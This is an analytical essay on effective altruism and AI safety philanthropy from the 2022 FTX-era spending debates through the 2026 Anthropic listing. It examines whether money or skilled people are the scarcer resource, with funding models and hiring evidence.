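The opposite complaint became prominent in spring 2022, after FTX's founders started the Future Fund to make longtermist grants. In *I feel anxious that there is all this money around* (2022), Nathan Young said he felt uneasy about the money but thought the feeling was mostly irrational. He had seen "little evidence" that the Future Fund or the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports community building, had lowered their standards for their main grants. But several people had contacted him about regranting,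 in which a fund lets individuals give away some of its money, and he thought a typical member of the EA community could get $10,000 more easily than a year earlier.

One commenter compared mid-level jobs at Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, which paid $100,000 to $170,000, with the executive director's job at Animal Charity Evaluators, which had only just reached about $94,000. Others defended the difference, arguing that pay should reflect impact and that AI safety groups had to compete with technology companies. Another commenter, who worked on both longtermist and other causes, said longtermist funders had told them not to worry about cost-effectiveness if spending more would help them grow a bit faster, while their other funders were more frugal. This is only one grantee's experience, but it is first-hand evidence that some longtermist funders were less careful with money.

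Rosenfeld (2022), in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, worried that free spending could harm the movement's image and judgement. People had asked him whether his transatlantic flights to a conference were a good use of charitable money, and whether weekend retreats for privileged students could be the most effective way to spend it. Other spending included EA groups' weekly restaurant dinners and a visitor programme in the Bahamas. He thought most of this spending was probably worthwhile, but he had heard objections from committed members as well as critics, and feared it would put off the people the movement most wanted.

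Rosenfeld worried that generous funding could distort people's judgement by giving them a reason to believe whatever the funders believe. A student who started a longtermist group could expect pay, free travel and a generous budget, and so had little incentive to question longtermism. He had met several organisers who were not convinced by it but followed the money anyway, and had heard people discuss, perhaps jokingly, pretending to be effective altruists for a free trip. He presented these as anecdotes. He thought the risk was greatest in longtermist work because it had the most money and the weakest feedback on whether projects succeed.

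Several people defended the spending with their own anecdotes. One commenter had taken the community's earlier reluctance to spend as a sign that it was not serious about its ideals. Another, who hired staff, heard more candidates ask why an important job did not pay far above the market rate than ask why it paid so much. Todd argued that frugality had once been a hard-to-fake sign of altruism, but that it also kept out people from poor backgrounds and those with dependents. He suggested other signals, such as giving away 10% of income. These are reasonable answers to the worry about image, but they do less to answer the worry about judgement, because a salary that attracts good people also gives them a reason not to question their work.

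Other critics worried about people who did not share the movement's aims. A Forum post from May 2022 argued that losing half the money to such people would be tolerable, since it would only halve the good that donors did. The post saw a greater danger in their gaining influence and hiding information from funders, as self-serving managers do in large companies. Its evidence was thin, consisting mainly of second-hand remarks about how easily the right words brought free things, and one grant recipient who admitted having a weak case by the donor's own standards. A month earlier, a pseudonymous user had claimed to know of 16-year-olds who received more than the median American salary, and to have heard of online groups devoted to gaming grant applications. When a reader asked for evidence, the user described it as hearsay and anecdotes. Both writers still wanted donors to keep funding generously.

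Oliver Habryka, who ran the online forum LessWrong, thought the money would reward deception. He shared an internal memo about this in a comment on *EA and the current funding situation* (2022), a post by William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism (EA). Habryka expected that within five years someone might work full-time on figuring out how to get money or status from a particular EA leader. He compared this with academia, where researchers in competitive fields had told him that 25% to 75% of their lunch conversation was about impressing committees and getting positions.

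This was a forecast, and Habryka gave no examples of misspent grants. He did fear that he had started asking which plans could absorb all the money instead of which were most likely to succeed. He also warned that if donors disliked how people used their money and reputations, surprisingly little of the "pledged" money might ever arrive. That is an objection to Todd's whole measure of committed funds. Much of the money did vanish that November, but the cause was FTX's collapse.

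### Does a 95% rejection rate answer the critics?

In the post, MacAskill agreed that extravagance could damage the movement, and asked people to treat spending with moral seriousness. But he thought not using the money would also be a failure, and perhaps a more likely one. It is less visible, because people aren't criticised for charities they never start. At a 5% return, donors would have to give away about $2 billion a year to stop their wealth from growing. If the Future Fund gave $300 million in 2022, that would be $1.2 billion less than the yearly return on the fortunes of Bankman-Fried and his co-founder Gary Wang.

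MacAskill therefore wanted donors to test more projects and spend less time assessing small ones in advance. He imagined a donor who makes 100 grants of $100,000 each, of which 99 achieve nothing. The remaining grant reveals a project that can absorb $100 million and is 20% more cost-effective than the donor's last dollar. The donor spends $10 million on the grants and gains the equivalent of $20 million. On these numbers, the grants would break even if one in 200 succeeded.

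The calculation only works if the donor can recognise the success. That is difficult in AI safety because it may take years to learn whether research has reduced a risk. It is even harder if grantees put their effort into looking successful, as Habryka feared.

MacAskill also maintained that the bar for funding was "still extremely high", citing the Future Fund's rejection of over 95% of applications in its recent open call. This is good evidence that not everyone who asked for money got it, and it supports Freeman's point that many people still went without. It is weaker evidence about standards, because the rejection rate also depends on who applies. Suppose a fund receives 200 applications and accepts the best 20, rejecting 90%. The next year, rumours that grants are easy to get attract 1,000 mostly weak applications, and the fund accepts 50, including some it would previously have rejected.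 The rejection rate has risen to 95% even though the standard has fallen.

People could also get money outside the open call, including through regranting. A commenter under *We need more nuance regarding funding gaps* reported that the EA Infrastructure Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund had recently had "pretty high acceptance rates". A rejection rate also doesn't show how the successful 5% spent their grants, or whether they had told the funders what they wanted to hear.

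Todd's figures for the bar are more direct evidence about standards. If the longtermist bar fell from 10 units to 2, the weakest projects that donors funded in 2021 did a fifth as much good per dollar as the weakest in 2015. Donors with more money should lower their bar, so the drop is not evidence of carelessness. But it does mean that donors would have declined to fund some of the new direct-work jobs a few years earlier, so anyone leaving a well-paid career for such a job had reason to check whether it was one of them. To show carelessness, critics would have needed examples of grants that fell below even the new bar and that funders could have recognised as poor at the time. They had few, and according to *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (2025), the community was only starting to reckon with its new wealth when FTX collapsed.

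## Which was scarcer in AI safety after 2021, money or people?

After the 2022 crash, many AI safety projects ran short of money for about two years. By late 2026, new fortunes had made people look scarcer than money again, although donors could not yet spend most of that wealth.

### The crash

Technology shares fell in the first half of 2022, and by the middle of the year Open Philanthropy's assets had shrunk by about 40%. In November FTX went bankrupt, and the $16.5 billion that Todd had counted for its founders was lost. Todd had warned of such a crash but expected the surplus to last at least five years, whereas AI safety funders were short of money within two years.

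Cutting Todd's figure for Good Ventures by 40% and removing FTX leaves $20.6 billion of his $46.1 billion. This is a rough estimate, because the 40% fall started from a later date than his figure. Under Todd's formula, that capital still yields $187 million a year more than the payroll of 2,250 people, so the formula would have shown a surplus throughout the shortage that followed. The formula leaves out most of what donors pay for and assumes they are willing to fund everyone.

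The Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Open Philanthropy, by far the largest remaining funder, paused most new longtermist commitments and resumed them in January 2023 with a higher bar for funding. In May 2023 80,000 Hours revised its advice to be somewhat more favourable to earning to give, now that there was less money.

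A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum later recalled that FTX had perhaps doubled the money for AI safety, and that many people had left well-paid jobs to start new organisations. When FTX's money disappeared, more people were competing for about as much funding as before FTX. The commenter guessed that perhaps hundreds had made career sacrifices that were hard to reverse. This is one person's guess, but it counts against Todd's belief in 2022 that talk of an overhang had not led anyone into the wrong career.

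### The shortage of 2023 and 2024

For years, grantmakers had told John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, that they lacked promising people and projects, not money. In July 2023, he wrote in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that this had reversed within a month or two. He had heard that one new grant programme received far more promising applications than it could fund, and that the Long-Term Future Fund could not afford all the grants it wanted to make. His evidence was mostly word of mouth, and he did not know whether the shortage would last. If it did, he thought earning to give for alignment might look useful again.

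The number of people had also grown. OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month FTX collapsed, and interest in AI safety rose quickly afterwards. In December 2024, Todd wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that funding did not seem to have kept pace. He had just advised on a grant round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder, which had planned to give between $5 million and $15 million. It gave over $19 million and still could not fill all the funding gaps. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, received $250,000, but Todd would have been happy to see it get $1 million.

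Over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, which had recently stopped funding several kinds of work:

- many Republican-leaning think tanks
- "post-alignment" causes, such as the possible sentience of digital minds
- the rationality community, including LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute
- outreach to high school students

Good Ventures also gave little or nothing to political campaigns, many think tanks outside the United States that did not want to appear under American influence, and groups that Open Philanthropy judged below its bar. Todd guessed that organisations in all these categories had access to only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He estimated that they faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other groups in the grant round he had seen.

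That was a good reason for a donor to choose these groups over others, but a weaker reason to change careers. Even if donations had become three times as valuable, a research leader whom Todd had once valued at $3 million a year in donations would still have been worth $1 million a year.

### How can a field have rich donors and unfunded projects?

One reason is that, as in 2021, a project that Open Philanthropy, the main donor, rejected had few other sources of funding. The rejection might be reasonable, but the staff could also be wrong, and Todd thought some of the work they had turned down might deserve support.

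American law also limits what large donors can fund. Private foundations cannot pay for political campaigns and can do little to fund lobbying groups. An individual can give at most $7,000 directly to a campaign, so a billionaire's direct donation cannot replace those of a thousand ordinary donors.

The third cause is a lack of grantmakers. Coefficient Giving's team for technical AI safety tripled its staff in about a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. The team judged that impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If that is right, a shortage of staff, rather than of good projects, limited its grants in 2024. But the team was assessing its own grants, and it will take years to learn whether much of the research was useful.

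The same shortage bears on the 2021 dispute about whether a large donor's money sits idle when small donors fund work it would otherwise have funded. Todd's critic thought it would, at least in the short run. A senior grantmaker at Coefficient Giving has since written that if the organisation hires one fewer grantmaker, the millions that person would have directed usually wait another year, which supports the critic's view. A small donor therefore does more good by funding work that Coefficient Giving will not support or has no time to assess. Coefficient Giving estimated that the opportunities it recommended to outside donors were typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' last dollar in AI safety.

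### The fortunes of 2026

In 2021, Todd thought another donor with around $20 billion would more likely than not appear in the coming years. On paper, the AI companies have proved him right several times over. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI, and Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026).

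Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, at $83 each. At that price, and with OpenAI at its private valuation from earlier in the year, the sums looked like this:

| Source | Paper value ($ billion) | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | About 220 | $25 billion committed, with no fixed schedule |
| Anthropic co-founders' pledge | 112 | Revocable; lockup of up to a year |
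| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company owns | 70 | No timetable for grants |
| Anthropic employees' pledges, with the company's matching shares | 66 | Most holders locked in until spring 2027 |

The total is about $468 billion, ten times Todd's $46 billion. But Todd counted money he expected to go to EA causes, and nobody has promised most of this wealth to them. The OpenAI Foundation also funds life sciences and community programmes. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the founders' pledge as a response to the concentration of wealth. The Public Benefit Fund might pay groups of people directly, including workers affected by AI.

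### How much could donors spend by December 2026?

Donors could spend very little of their Anthropic wealth. Most Anthropic shareholders have to wait up to 180 days before selling. The founders have to wait up to 365 days, though they may sell some of their shares at around 180 days. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with the timing, amounts and recipients undecided. Employees could delay the money further by putting shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no annual payout requirement.

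The share sale itself freed little cash for donors. According to Anthropic (2026), the company sold all but 23.6 million of the 980 million shares on offer. Existing shareholders sold those 23.6 million, worth about $2 billion.

Anthropic itself had also announced gifts. Canelakes lists $200 million for studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits, $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, and $40 million for Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Of this $440 million, only the $40 million for Public First Action clearly goes towards AI safety, and it is political spending.

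The value of the pledges also rose and fell with the share price. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November. Five days later they fell below the $83 offer price for the first time (Dina, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, 2026), touching $75.61 before closing at $81.91 (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). Between the opening price and that low, the founders' pledge lost about $48 billion on paper, more than all the money Todd had counted in 2021. The shares had recovered to $91.88 by 4 December (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*, 2026).

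As in 2021, a few holdings make up almost all of the expected money, their owners cannot quickly sell them, and the pledges are not binding. The holdings may be more closely linked than they were then, because a loss of confidence in AI would hurt both OpenAI and Anthropic. By 2021 Good Ventures had already been making large grants for years, whereas most of the new donors have yet to show how they will give.

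But Anthropic's shares, unlike FTX's, trade on a public market, and Sataua reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's founders also have less reason than most founders to keep their shares, because under the planned governance structure each could give away 98% of their stake and still help decide how to cast the founders' controlling vote.

### A model of the coming money

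In July 2026, before the listing, PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, tried to work out how much of the new wealth could reach AI safety. The model starts with two pools, $221.5 billion from the OpenAI Foundation and $78.3 billion from Anthropic's founders. It then makes assumptions about when the owners can sell, how much they pay out each year and what share goes to AI safety in a strict sense. It also estimates how much the field could use responsibly, given the people available. In the base case:

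| | 2025 | 2027 | 2028 | 2033 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual money for AI safety ($ billion) | 0.22 | 0.41 | 6.84 | 6.84 | 6.84 |
| Amount the field could use ($ billion) | – | – | 0.92 | At least 6.84 | 14.86 |

In the model, funding rises almost seventeenfold in 2028 because both pools become available that year. The field can use only 13% of the money at first, and about $20 billion in unspent money accumulates by the end of 2032. From 2033 the field can use all the funding on offer, and by 2035 it could use more than twice as much, which would make money the scarcer resource again.

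PierreChuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast, and the results depend heavily on the assumptions. The yearly flows to AI safety work out to about 4.7% of the founders' pledged wealth and about 1.4% of the OpenAI Foundation's pool. Neither has promised to give at such rates. If the founders gave a tenth as much to AI safety as the model assumes, the 2028 total would be about $3.5 billion, still nearly four times what the field could use. If both the founders and the foundation gave a tenth as much, the total would be $0.68 billion, and there would be no surplus.

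The reversal in 2033 depends on how fast the field can grow. Its capacity would have to rise by almost 50% a year to get from $0.92 billion to $6.84 billion in five years. At 30% a year, it would not catch up until 2036.

The starting point is also uncertain. In March 2026 a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker expected AI safety grantmakers to direct over $1 billion that year, more than the model's estimate of what the field could use in 2028. The two figures may define AI safety differently, but the gap suggests that the model could understate what the field can absorb. But the listing suggests that the model could also understate the money available. At $83 a share, the founders' pledge is worth 43% more than the model assumed, which would raise the 2028 total to about $8.4 billion if nothing else changed.

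### Which people are scarce?

The field does not lack applicants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of what people had published about hiring up to April 2026, expects research fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026 alone. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of those who apply. The review identifies shortages mainly of experienced people:

- senior researchers and research managers, who can supervise the new graduates
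- information security specialists, whose skills nearly half of the AI companies' posts on the 80,000 Hours job board required
- policy staff who also understand the technology, and experienced political operators
- senior operations staff, without whom an organisation may be unable to grow
- grantmakers

This matches Todd's 2021 account, in which a lack of leaders kept junior applicants out of work. According to the review, recent progress in AI has shifted demand further towards senior people, so junior researchers may become less useful to employers just as the fellowships are training more of them.

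But the evidence is poor. The latest good count of people in the field the reviewer could find was Todd's, from 2023. The fullest public account of hiring in AI governance, by Sam Clarke, is from the same year. The claim that the field lacks founders rests on anecdotes. Much of the other evidence comes from Coefficient Giving's grantmakers and from MATS, who know the field well but are also recruiting the kinds of people they describe as scarce. The reviewer, who had spent four months in AI safety, acknowledged that relying on so few sources could bias the results.

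One reader disputed the claim that almost nobody outside the community had experience building a field. The reader argued that environmental, labour and religious movements employ tens of thousands of organisers, so AI safety groups might be looking in the wrong places. If so, part of the shortage exists because employers prefer people who already know AI safety well. Todd had defended that preference in 2021, but it may be less necessary for operations or political work than for alignment research.

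### The career dispute returns

The expected money revived the 2021 argument. In 2026 one Forum writer advised people to join or found a philanthropic start-up rather than earn to give. Another reasoned that if a cause had twice as much money, its next opportunity might do only half as much good, which again assumes logarithmic returns.

Some people doubted that the money would come. One commenter argued that people who promise to give away great fortunes rarely do, and offered an even bet that Dario Amodei would donate less than $1 billion before June 2027. But others pointed to his donations to GiveWell as a student and to the recent public commitment to the pledge by his sister and co-founder, Daniela Amodei. A commenter who had spoken to about half a dozen founders of global health and wellbeing charities reported that none had seen new interest from Anthropic's staff, and that some might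 have to close if their next grant application failed. Before the listing, an Anthropic employee warned people not to make hard-to-reverse career decisions on the assumption that the company would go public.

A different group argued that the coming wave of money made today's donors more important. New organisations need time to hire staff and earn trust, so a dollar given in 2026 may achieve things that one given in 2028 cannot. In 2019, Open Philanthropy made its first grant, of $250,000, to the student-run side project that became MATS, which now trains around 100 people at a time. Large funders are better at expanding such groups than at finding them, so early donors can influence where the later billions go.

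Independent donors can also fund work that the holders of the new fortunes may not. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, cannot take money from the OpenAI Foundation without compromising its independence. Some Forum commenters feared that Anthropic's wealth would go to technical research more than to campaigns to restrict AI companies, including Anthropic. Lobbying groups are short of money because gifts to them are not tax-deductible and foundations can give them little.

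These arguments apply more to people who already have money than to people choosing a career. A graduate who starts earning to give in 2026 will have little to donate before Anthropic's shareholders can sell in 2027. The $7,000 limit on campaign contributions also gives high earners little advantage, since many researchers could afford to give that amount. Lobbying groups are different, because they need large sums every year from individuals who can do without the tax deduction.
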